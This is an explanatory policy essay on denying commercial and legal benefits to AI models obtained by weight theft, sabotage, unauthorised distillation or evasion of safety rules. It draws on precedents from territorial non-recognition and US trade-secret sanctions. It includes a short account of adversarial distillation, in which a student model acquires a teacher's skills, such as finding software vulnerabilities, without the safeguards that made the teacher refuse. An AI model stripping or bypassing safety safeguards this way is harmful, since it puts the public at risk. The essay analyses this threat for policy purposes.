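# Denying advantage to AI capabilities obtained by theft, sabotage or evasion of safety rules

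## What it would mean to deny the advantage

Denying advantage is the idea that states, companies and customers should refuse to accept, or do business involving, an AI capability that its holder stole, gained by sabotaging a rival, or built by evading safety rules. The main purpose is deterrence. A thief who cannot sell a stolen model, rent chips to run it or use it to raise money has less reason to steal it. There are precedents in other areas, since many states accept a duty not to recognise territory taken by force, and the United States can block imports made with stolen trade secrets. How far these precedents apply to AI depends on what a model physically is and how easily people can copy it.

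### How developers build a model, and how others copy it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by giving it good worked answers to imitate, or by setting it problems and rewarding successful attempts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

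Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model and train it further. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chat page or an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's answers, but doesn't give the customer the weights.

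Answers alone are still very useful because a developer can use them for distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). In the simplest version, the developer writes prompts covering the skills it wants, collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to reproduce them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes some less obvious methods. A developer can prompt the teacher to reveal its step-by-step reasoning and train on that, use the teacher to remove errors from a training set, or have it grade the student's attempts at hard problems so that the student learns which strategies work.

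According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Fine-tuning starts from a student model that somebody has already trained at length, so this result doesn't show that 1,000 examples can reproduce a whole model. Distillation lets followers catch up cheaply, but it can't directly push the frontier forward because it needs a teacher model that already has the skill.

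Much distillation is ordinary engineering. The image-generation company Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium model into smaller ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. The dispute is over *unauthorised* distillation, which uses access that the provider has forbidden. US documents also call it adversarial distillation, a distillation attack or model extraction.

### Theft, sabotage, evasion, and a disputed fourth

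Theft is the most familiar kind of wrongful acquisition, and thieves can take weights, code or secrets. Weights are the most valuable of these, because a thief who has them avoids the whole cost of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Other thefts have happened. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a machine-written summary, describes hackers who took 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected.

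The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is much better documented. According to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files concerned the hardware and software of the data centres in which Google trains large models. The reports do not describe a model among the secrets. Ding meanwhile founded a company in China and circulated a document there with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. That line clearly describes a head start, which is the development time a wrongdoer saves by the wrongful act.

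Sabotage differs from theft because the saboteur copies nothing. A company that corrupts a rival's training data or damages its data centre moves ahead only relative to that rival. The saboteur's own model may be entirely its own work, so a rule that applies to tainted products would not cover it.

Evasion of safety rules means, for example, skipping a mandatory test, hiding a training run that exceeds a legal limit, or continuing to train during an agreed pause. Here too the model is the developer's own work, but a particular model came out of the breach, and the developer's records would in principle show how. The evasion harms the public, who bear a risk the rule was meant to spare them, and the competitors who lost time by obeying the rule. If those competitors expect the evader to keep its lead, they have a reason to stop obeying.

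Whether unauthorised distillation belongs on this list is contested. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls it "not obviously illegal" and goes through the American doctrines that might reach it:

- Copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers get no protection.
- Trade secret law requires secrecy, and a provider sells its answers to any customer who pays. There is one opening. In *Compulife v. Newman* the defendants had hired a hacker to scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and a federal appeals court held that the scraping was improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. But a paying API customer has express permission to send queries, which the scrapers lacked.
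- Contract binds the customer who accepted the provider's terms. Someone who buys harvested answers from a broker may have breached nothing.
- The main federal computer-crime statute punishes unauthorised access, and a subscriber with a valid key isn't breaking in.

CNAS takes a harsher view, largely because it considers different facts. Tiwari considers a distiller that has a valid account and pays its bills, while CNAS describes networks of fraudulent accounts and resellers that get around geographic blocks. CNAS argues that using false credentials may amount to wire fraud and may violate the same computer-crime statute. Tiwari and CNAS can both be right. The American security agencies drew a similar line when they accused six Chinese companies in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against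 U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but condemns these campaigns as malicious.

If a company did something wrong in getting access to another model's answers, the wrongdoing may not be detectable in the model trained on them. The same answers would produce the same model whether the company bought them with or without permission.

There is also a safety argument. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model can acquire a teacher model's skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities, without the safeguards that made the teacher refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in opposing distillation, but the mechanism is plausible. However, the objection is to what the student can do, so it would apply equally to a student trained with permission from the teacher's developer.

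### What others can withhold

Outsiders who want to deny the advantage have two quite different things they can do.

Non-recognition is refusing to treat a situation created by a wrongful act as lawful. For an AI model, this could deny the wrongdoer legal or reputational benefits, though the model could still run. A court could decline to enforce the wrongdoer's licence terms or ownership claims. The operators of a public ranking could remove the model, or a scientific journal could decline to credit its maker with the advance.

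Benefit denial means cutting off income and inputs by withholding customers, markets, finance, chips or cloud services from whoever gained by the wrongful act. Customers and investors matter once there is a product to sell, but chips and cloud services matter at every stage. Model weights are useless without hardware to run them, and improving a model takes even more hardware.

A government can deny the benefit of stolen technology without deciding who owns whatever the recipients have built. The United States did this in October 2026 when it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported. Ding was still appealing his conviction at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

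The tools also cover different things. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom nobody may supply controlled American items without a licence. It works for chips, but CNAS points out that the department does not currently count cloud computing or answers delivered through an API as controlled items. A listed company might therefore lose its chip supplier and still be able to send requests to an American model, which is the access a distiller needs. CNAS wants the president to close that gap with an emergency order barring the supply of such services to designated foreign companies.

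### Why nobody can hand the capability back

Restitution, the natural remedy for theft, works for a painting but not for a model, because copying the weights leaves the owner with the original. The owner instead loses exclusivity and the lead over competitors that came with it.

Ding was sentenced to 12 months less one day in prison, fined $25,000 and ordered to pay just over $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Google had never lost its files, so restitution could only take the form of money, which could not make anyone forget what the files contained.

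Suppose Firm A spends a year and $300 million training a model and keeps the weights on its own servers. Firm B copies the model without permission, spends two months improving it, and publishes the improved weights for anyone to download. If B would have needed fourteen months to get that far alone, copying the model saved it twelve months.

Suppose next that a court orders B to undo the wrong. B can delete its own copy, but by then thousands of strangers may have copies too. Hosting sites can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, says flatly that these models cannot be recalled once released. B's two months of honest work are also a problem, because they are stored in the same numbers as A's year of work, and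 B has no clean way to hand over one and keep the other.

Money could in theory make up the difference, if anybody knew how large it was. I got my twelve months by stipulating how long B would have taken alone, which nobody observes in a real case. CNAS likewise concedes that measuring what a developer gained from distillation would require training its model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. That would take proprietary inputs that outside analysts don't have and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

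### The four parts of a rule

Nobody can reverse the copying, so a rule has to address what happens afterwards. It would need to define a forbidden act, provide a way to establish the facts, set a consequence, and impose a third-party duty, which would bar people who did no wrong from dealing in what the wrongdoer gained.

The rule has to define the forbidden act so that it covers what B did without catching ordinary competition. Taking another firm's weights is easy to define, but distilling another firm's model is harder. Two bills before Congress in 2026 address distillation, but Tiwari notes that both apply only to foreign adversaries and foreign entities of concern. Neither bill would apply if A and B were both Californian companies.

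Investigators have to answer at least two separate questions: whether B's model descends from A's, and who did the copying and on whose behalf (attribution). They may be able to answer one but not the other. A jury convicted Ding of both trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but in August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. Mint reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period charged, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. That record could support a consequence aimed at Ding's companies, but one aimed at the Chinese state would need more evidence.

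The consequence is some mixture of non-recognition and benefit denial, and someone has to decide how long it lasts. A ban as long as the head start B gained by copying would put B roughly where it would have been otherwise, if anyone could estimate that length. But it would deter little if B expected to get caught only some of the time. A permanent ban would deter more, though it would also block the use of whatever B added to the copied work.

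Because B published the weights, denying the advantage depends mainly on the duty placed on third parties. B may have few paying customers to lose. The beneficiaries now are a university that downloaded the model in good faith, a cloud company that hosts it, and a start-up that has built a medical product on it. If they have no duty, B's version keeps spreading, and other developers can distil from it in turn. A strict duty would force the start-up to withdraw its product because of a theft it had no part in and perhaps no means of discovering.

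## Territory taken by force and the duty not to recognise it

When one state takes land from another by force, international law already forbids every other state, including those that have done no wrong, from treating the result as lawful or helping the taker keep it. Governments and courts developed this rule over about seventy years, mostly in response to particular invasions, and the early results were poor.

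### Manchuria, Ethiopia, the Baltic states and Kuwait

The Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. By the following January it had destroyed the last Chinese administration in the south of the region, and the US Secretary of State sent identical notes to Japan and China. Stimson (1932), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)*, said that the United States "cannot admit the legality of any situation de facto" and did not intend to recognise any arrangement made by means contrary to the Pact of Paris. Japan and the other signatories of that 1928 treaty had given up war as a tool of national policy.

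Historians call this the Stimson doctrine. It required very little of the United States, since Stimson offered no troops and President Herbert Hoover had made clear that he would not support economic sanctions. Stimson also had American business in mind, since his note expressly covered US treaty rights in China and the "open door" policy on access to Chinese trade.

On 11 March 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, endorsed the same principle for the League's members. Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria, called Manchukuo, ten days earlier. The Assembly voted 42 to 1 against Japan in February 1933, and Japan left the League. By 1943, 22 governments had recognised Manchukuo, many of them allied with or controlled by Japan or Germany. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Stimson Doctrine*, Japan largely ignored the doctrine and kept expanding.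 It held Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and proclaimed its annexation in May 1936. This time League members did impose economic sanctions, but they left out oil and lifted the sanctions two months after the annexation. In 1938 Britain and France ended their refusal to recognise Italian rule, largely because they hoped to keep Mussolini from siding with Hitler.

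The Baltic states are a stronger example in the policy's favour. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and the United States and many other Western governments refused to recognise the annexation until the three countries regained their independence in 1991. The United States froze the Baltic states' assets in America so that the Soviet Union could not collect them, and it let Baltic diplomats keep working there. These measures did not weaken Soviet control of the three countries, but they preserved the countries' legal claim to statehood for half a century. This helped them to present independence as the restoration of existing states.

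Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and declared a "comprehensive and eternal merger". A week after the invasion, the UN Security Council decided in Resolution 662 that the annexation had "no legal validity" and called on all states to avoid any dealing that might imply recognition, even indirectly. No state recognised the annexation, according to the official commentary on the modern rule in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*. Iraq lost Kuwait within seven months, but the Security Council had also imposed an embargo, and a military coalition drove the Iraqi army out. Kuwait is therefore weak evidence for what non-recognition can do alone.

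### The rule as it stands

The modern wording comes from the International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law. Its articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but international courts cite them.

Article 40 applies when a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, which is a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree among themselves to set it aside. A breach is serious if it involves "a gross or systematic failure" to meet the obligation. The Commission's examples of peremptory norms include the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture.

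Article 41 then sets out what other states must do:

- They must cooperate, by lawful means, to bring the breach to an end. The Commission concedes in its commentary that this may go further than existing law.
- They must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful. This covers formal recognition and also any act that would imply it.
- They must not give aid or assistance in maintaining the situation. A state that had no part in an invasion can therefore still break the rule afterwards, by helping the invader to stay.

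Even the injured state cannot release other states from the duty. According to the United Nations commentary, if an invader pressures the injured state into accepting its loss, the rest of the world still has its own interest in a just settlement.

It is less clear how much the duty adds in practice. The international lawyer Dawidowicz surveys state practice in *The Obligation of Non-Recognition of an Unlawful Situation*. He finds good evidence for the duty where a state took land by force, practised apartheid or racial discrimination, denied a people self-determination or broke the basic rules of war. He finds virtually none for other peremptory norms.

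He explains this by saying that the breach has to give the wrongdoer a legal claim that other states can deny. A state that annexes a province claims sovereignty over it, and others can reject that claim. But a state that commits torture or genocide does not usually claim any new status or right. Other states can condemn it, punish individuals and cut off aid, but it's hard to say what they would refuse to recognise.

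The fullest judicial account of the duty concerns Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory, then called South West Africa, under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966 because of South Africa's conduct there, including apartheid, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. The Council then asked what legal consequences this had for other states.

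In its advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1971) said that member states must not make treaties with South Africa in which it purported to act for Namibia. They must also withdraw any consuls they had in Namibia and abstain from economic dealings with South Africa concerning Namibia that "may entrench its authority over the Territory".

The Court made an exception for the inhabitants. It said non-recognition should not deprive them of the advantages of international cooperation. South Africa's official acts in the territory were invalid, but this did not apply to acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages. Without the exception, a Namibian couple's marriage could have gone unrecognised by every foreign authority. Dawidowicz notes that Judge Petrén wanted to limit the whole duty to diplomatic relations and formal acts of recognition, because ordinary officials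 sometimes need to deal with whoever is actually in charge.

### How the duty reaches trade

Most governments never have to decide whether to open an embassy in an unrecognised territory, but their customs officers may have to decide whether to admit its produce. Turkish forces intervened in Cyprus in 1974, and a buffer zone has divided the island since. The Turkish Cypriot authorities in the north later declared a state that no member of the European Community recognised. Britain was still letting in produce from the north, so citrus growers in the south and the Cypriot potato marketing board went to court in London. Lawyers call the case *Anastasiou*, after one of the growers.

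The dispute was about two kinds of certificate. A movement certificate proved that goods came from Cyprus and so qualified for a lower tariff. A phytosanitary certificate confirmed that plants had been inspected, and citrus fruit and potatoes could not enter the Community without one. British customs refused movement certificates with the stamp of the "Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus", but accepted certificates from the north if the stamp read "Cyprus Customs Authorities".

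Britain and the European Commission argued that accepting the certificates did not amount to recognition and that refusing them would discriminate against Turkish Cypriots. The Commission relied on the Namibia exception. In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1994), the Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected these arguments. It reasoned that a certificate is useful because the importing country trusts the authority that issued it and can ask that authority to investigate doubtful ones. European officials could not cooperate in this way with an authority that none of their governments recognised. On Namibia, the court said only that the two situations were not comparable in law or in fact.

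The London court had also asked whether it would matter if checks in the north were as dependable as those in the south. The Court of Justice of the European Communities answered that it would not. The exporters lost because they needed a document that only the Republic of Cyprus could issue. The Court never held that northern produce was contaminated or that buying it was wrong in itself.

They soon tried another route. By 2001 the growers were complaining to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that fruit from the north was arriving through Turkey with Turkish certificates, according to a case summary listed under *TV10 v Commissariaat voor de Media (Judgment)*.

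The European Union has acted more directly against Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. It has banned imports of Crimean products since June 2014 and also restricts investment and tourism there. Ukrinform's *EU Council extends sanctions over illegal annexation of Crimea for another year* reported that EU governments renewed the measures in June 2026, until 23 June 2027. The original import ban exempted goods for which Ukraine had issued a certificate of origin, so a Crimean producer could in principle still sell to European customers by going through the government that the EU recognises.

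In July 2024 the International Court of Justice addressed trade again, in an advisory opinion that found Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful. It said other states must abstain from trade dealings with Israel concerning the territory that may entrench that presence, and must take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps maintain the situation. The second requirement arguably obliges governments to restrain private companies too. Advisory opinions don't bind states as judgments do, but this is the closest the Court has come to describing the kind of duty an AI rule would need.

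### Where the analogy with AI fails

If a government's hackers stole Firm A's weights and passed them to Firm B, the theft would meet few of the conditions for the duty not to recognise territory taken by force.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) list eight peremptory norms: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. The list does not include a prohibition on stealing technology or anything close to it. It isn't exhaustive, but a new norm needs acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States". Statements by companies cannot count towards that majority, so the AI industry could not create such a norm by signing a pledge.

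International law does not even have a general ban on peacetime espionage, and most states spy on one another while punishing foreign spies under their own criminal law. Particular methods can break other rules, for example if agents enter a country without its consent or diplomats abuse their posts. Governments disagree about whether hacking into computers abroad in itself violates the other country's sovereignty. The 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain was a political commitment and is not legally binding.

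The legal case for refusing to recognise AI capabilities gained by evading safety rules is currently no stronger. If states agreed by treaty to limit training runs, a state that exceeded the limit would have to end the breach and make reparation to the other parties, but an ordinary treaty breach would not trigger the duty of non-recognition in Article 41. The parties could write a non-recognition clause into the treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined.

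Article 40 applies to breaches by a state. Employees or companies commit many thefts of technology, and investigators would have to connect a theft to a government before the rule could apply. American prosecutors did not convince the trial judge of such a connection in the Ding case.

A conqueror can control land without having legal title to it. Foreign governments can then reject its passports, foreign courts can disregard its property deeds, and investors can't be sure of keeping what they buy. The conqueror may gain title over time if enough states acquiesce. Dawidowicz describes the purpose of non-recognition as preventing an accomplished fact from gradually becoming a legal right.

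B can load the stolen weights onto its chips, and the model will write the same code whether or not any government or court regards B as the owner. B doesn't need to claim A's property either, and would more likely deny the theft and say that it had trained the model itself. On Dawidowicz's test, then, most of what B has gained is not a legal claim that others could refuse to recognise.

**Knowledge and time.** Everyone could see Iraqi troops in Kuwait, and the Security Council responded within a week. Under the United Nations commentary, the ban on assistance applies without proof that a state knew about the breach, because it is "hardly conceivable" that a state would not have noticed. When model weights are stolen, however, a cloud company's government may not know where a customer's model came from, and even A may not know that a copy exists.

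Non-recognition has also worked slowly where it has worked at all. The Baltic states waited 51 years, and their claim to the land did not weaken in that time. B's head start in the earlier example was twelve months. B would probably have replaced its model with a better one before an international court gave an opinion on it.

### What outsiders can still refuse

The best reply to these objections is that, besides a working model, B wants income and standing, which depend on other people. States can deny B these benefits without a duty under Article 41, since they can restrict trade under their own laws, within the limits of their trade agreements.

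The aircraft Iraq seized when it invaded Kuwait are a better comparison than the land. Iraqi forces flew ten Kuwait Airways airliners to Iraq, where a government decree transferred them to the state airline, Iraqi Airways. Like a model, an airliner works for whoever has it. Yet foreign courts denied Iraqi claims arising from the annexation, as Dawidowicz notes, and in 2002 the House of Lords refused to give effect to the decree and held Iraqi Airways liable in damages. Non-recognition mattered because the airline needed the decree as a defence to Kuwait's claim, and because the English courts had jurisdiction over it. A could hope for a similar result if B had offices or assets in a country whose courts would hear the case. A would first have to prove the theft, whereas nobody doubted where the airliners had come from.

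Crimea is a fair test of how far economic refusal can go. Russia doesn't need the EU's agreement to govern the peninsula, just as B doesn't need anyone's agreement to run its model, but the import ban reduces what Crimea is worth to whoever controls it. The ban may also discourage other governments from annexing land, although nobody can observe invasions that did not happen. Russia still holds Crimea twelve years later, so anyone proposing similar measures for AI should expect them to make the model less valuable to B rather than make B give it up.

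*Anastasiou* suggests a way to avoid having to prove each theft. The exporter had to produce the right certificate, so the importing country did not have to show that anything was wrong with the lemons. A cloud company or government buyer could similarly ask every developer for a provenance record, meaning evidence kept during training that shows what data, code and computing power went into the model. This would shift much of the burden of proof onto B. It could also shut out honest developers in countries whose auditors foreigners don't trust, just as reliable checks did not help the growers of northern Cyprus.

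Refusal also has to be fairly widespread to hurt B, which may have a large home market. A government whose own companies can't build a comparable model has a reason to welcome B's, especially if it's cheap. Britain and France gave up on Ethiopia in the hope of an alliance they never got. Published weights are also harder to stop than fruit shipped through Turkey, because they don't have to pass a customs post.

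Finally, a rule of refusal would need some version of the exception for Namibia's inhabitants. One case for it is the start-up that built a medical product on B's published weights before anyone knew of the theft. Its patients are as innocent as the Namibian couple with the marriage certificate, and withdrawing the product could harm them. The start-up's position is different because it is running a business, and the European judges refused to extend the Namibia exception to trade in lemons. A reasonable compromise would let existing patients keep the product but bar the start-up from paying B or adopting B's next model.

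## Commercial cyber theft: the 2015 pledge and the Fujian Jinhua case

In 2015 the United States and China each pledged not to engage in cyber theft for commercial gain. US administrations have since relied more on sanctions and export controls, which can hurt a company that uses stolen secrets even if someone else stole them.

### What Obama and Xi agreed

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, President Barack Obama announced that the United States and China had reached a "common understanding". According to the text reproduced by the legal news site Conventus Law (2015), each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

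The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The agreement provided for no inspections and no outside body to rule on alleged breaches. If an American company found an intruder in its network, the US government could ask China to investigate and object if the response was inadequate. "The question now is: Are words followed by action?" Obama said beside Xi (Los Angeles Times, 2015). He threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who continued.

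The pledge left a great deal alone:

- Governments could still hack for military, diplomatic or security purposes. A state that stole a model's weights for its own intelligence service, with no intention of helping a company, would not have broken the promise.
- It bound governments, so a company that hacked a rival without official support was outside it.
- It covered theft by cyber means. A government could still pay an employee to carry out documents on paper.
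- It did not require anyone to stop using secrets that hackers had already taken.

Obama said at the same press conference that the United States did not spy on foreign companies for commercial gain, so by his government's own account, the pledge did not require it to give up anything.

In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted nearly the same language at their summit in Antalya, Turkey. This extended the pledge to other governments with capable hackers, including Russia's. The G20 statement was also a political commitment, with no arrangement for checking whether governments kept it.

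### Why the intrusions fell

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye counted network compromises, defined as successful remote entry into a victim's network, using its investigations for breached companies, its monitoring of customers' networks and data from its security products. It attributed intrusions to 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, based on clues such as their tools, working hours, language settings and choice of targets.

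Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye found 262 compromises by these groups, 182 of them on American networks and 80 at organisations in 25 other countries. The monthly number fell steeply. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% drop in two years and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it, though it may have helped sustain it. There was a further dip just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Chinese officials might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the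 chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see the groups take any data.

American pressure is one plausible cause of the decline. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama created a sanctions programme against hackers, and that summer newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. The decline began around the time of the charges, and the sanctions threat may explain why Xi agreed to the pledge. If so, the threat of benefit denial had some effect before the United States sanctioned anyone under the programme.

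Changes within China fit the dates about as well as American pressure does. Xi was centralising control of military hacking while an anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of the earlier theft may have been the work of soldiers acting on the side, and a leadership that wanted more disciplined spying would have stopped it for its own reasons. FireEye credited these reforms, American pressure and the public exposure of Chinese operations, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

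Some of the fall may also reflect a shift to targets in other countries. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), a researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky described a flurry of new spying on Russian agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea. FireEye's figures include other countries, but the company acknowledged that its view of each region depended on where it had customers.

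The count may also have missed recent intrusions, as the blog emptywheel pointed out at the time. Companies often discover an intrusion months or years after it starts, so the totals for 2015 and 2016 could have risen later as more victims called FireEye in. In one of the report's own cases, for example, a group that broke into an American software company in December 2012 was still returning to its network in early 2016. Late discovery probably can't explain all of such a large fall, but it makes the last part of the graph less reliable.

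Even a complete count of intrusions would not show whether China had kept its promise, because the intent behind an intrusion determined whether it broke the promise. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which could help both an air force and a commercial manufacturer. It said it could not firmly classify such a theft without seeing how the thieves used the data.

In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese hackers were still stealing from American companies. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a hacking campaign against technology companies. Officials said the campaign broke the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusation, and no court ruled on it because the defendants never came to trial.

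I think American pressure and Xi's reforms together explain most of the fall, and that the pledge was more a result of the pressure than a separate cause. I base this mostly on timing, which is not strong evidence.

### Sanctions on people who use stolen secrets

Obama's sanctions programme, Executive Order 13694, allows the Treasury to freeze the American assets of people behind serious malicious hacking and to bar Americans from dealing with them. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-Of-Its-Kind Sanctions*, the order also covers those who "receive or use trade secrets misappropriated through cyber-enabled means" for commercial advantage. A manufacturer could therefore face sanctions for using a stolen design even if it had no part in the hacking. Later presidents have amended the order, most recently through Executive Order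 14306 in 2025.

The Treasury has used the order regularly since December 2016, mainly against government hackers, ransomware gangs and their helpers, and much less against ordinary companies that profited from stolen secrets.

Congress went further with the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Its central test is whether a foreign person "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must also have contributed to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to result in one. The Act doesn't require hacking, so it can apply to trade secrets an employee copied.

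It also applies to those who gave significant support to the theft, to companies they own or control, and to the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. The president must choose at least five of twelve sanctions for each company he identifies. The sanctions listed in King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) include freezing the company's property, stopping American bank loans above $10 million, barring American investment and putting the company on the Entity List.

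The president's duty to impose sanctions begins only once he determines that someone meets the test, and he can waive it in the national interest. The Act called for a first report to Congress within 180 days and further reports at least once a year, but the government sanctioned no one under the Act for more than three years.

The United States has publicly used the Act at least twice, both times in 2026. In February it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells tools for breaking into software. Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen eight such tools from his employer and sold them to the company for cryptocurrency. He had pleaded guilty, so the theft behind the sanctions was not in dispute, and a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The State Department also sanctioned the company's owner and an affiliate in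 the United Arab Emirates, and the Treasury sanctioned all three under the hacking order on the same day.

The October sanctions over Ding's thefts from Google are a harder case. The five Chinese entities sanctioned are Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that, according to the State Department, MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

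Ding copied files to his personal account from May 2022 to April 2023, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act applies only to thefts on or after 5 January 2023, so more than half of that period falls outside it. The State Department accordingly said that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from theft after that date.

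MiraclePlus denies that it invested in Zhisuan. It also says the American government gave it no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The jury that convicted Ding did not have to decide what MiraclePlus did or knew. The State Department says Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's technology when he applied to the incubator, which might have made a careful investor suspicious. But engineers often mention what they learned at a previous employer, and most haven't stolen anything.

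Sanctions on an investor are a strong form of third-party duty because they give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. They can also harm people with little connection to the theft. MiraclePlus has backed many other start-ups, including an AI company and a robot maker that are considering stock market listings in Hong Kong. The sanctions bar Americans from making significant investments in the five listed entities, and a licence gives some existing business until 19 January 2027 to wind down, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

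The Act may not cover distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that a large body of extracted answers could qualify as a trade secret but says this would be a new interpretation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises against leading with the Act for that reason. These doubts would not arise over stolen weights that a developer had kept secret.

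Other countries can write similar laws. A week after the Ding sanctions, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it punish foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets in ways that threaten China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The Legal 500's *China's Ministry Of Commerce Proposes Sanctions On Foreign Companies* (2026) lists bans on trade and investment, restrictions on entry, and fines among the penalties. The draft doesn't define a "Chinese trade secret", so the ministry could punish a company that is merely inconvenient as well as a real thief. Foreign governments may suspect that the United States also punishes companies for being inconvenient.

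### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from several US departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, decides which foreign parties go on the Entity List. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. It can list a party without a trial or proof of a crime.

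The licence requirement applies to some goods made abroad with American technology as well as to goods shipped from the United States. The committee often adds a presumption of denial, meaning officials will normally refuse the licence. A majority of the committee can add a company to the list. The company can later ask to be removed, but that takes a unanimous vote.

Listed companies can sometimes get round the restrictions by setting up new, unlisted subsidiaries. Just Security cites research by the risk intelligence firm Kharon which found that some Chinese technology companies had done this within weeks. In September 2025 the Commerce Department made the restrictions apply automatically to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It then suspended this rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

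### Fujian Jinhua

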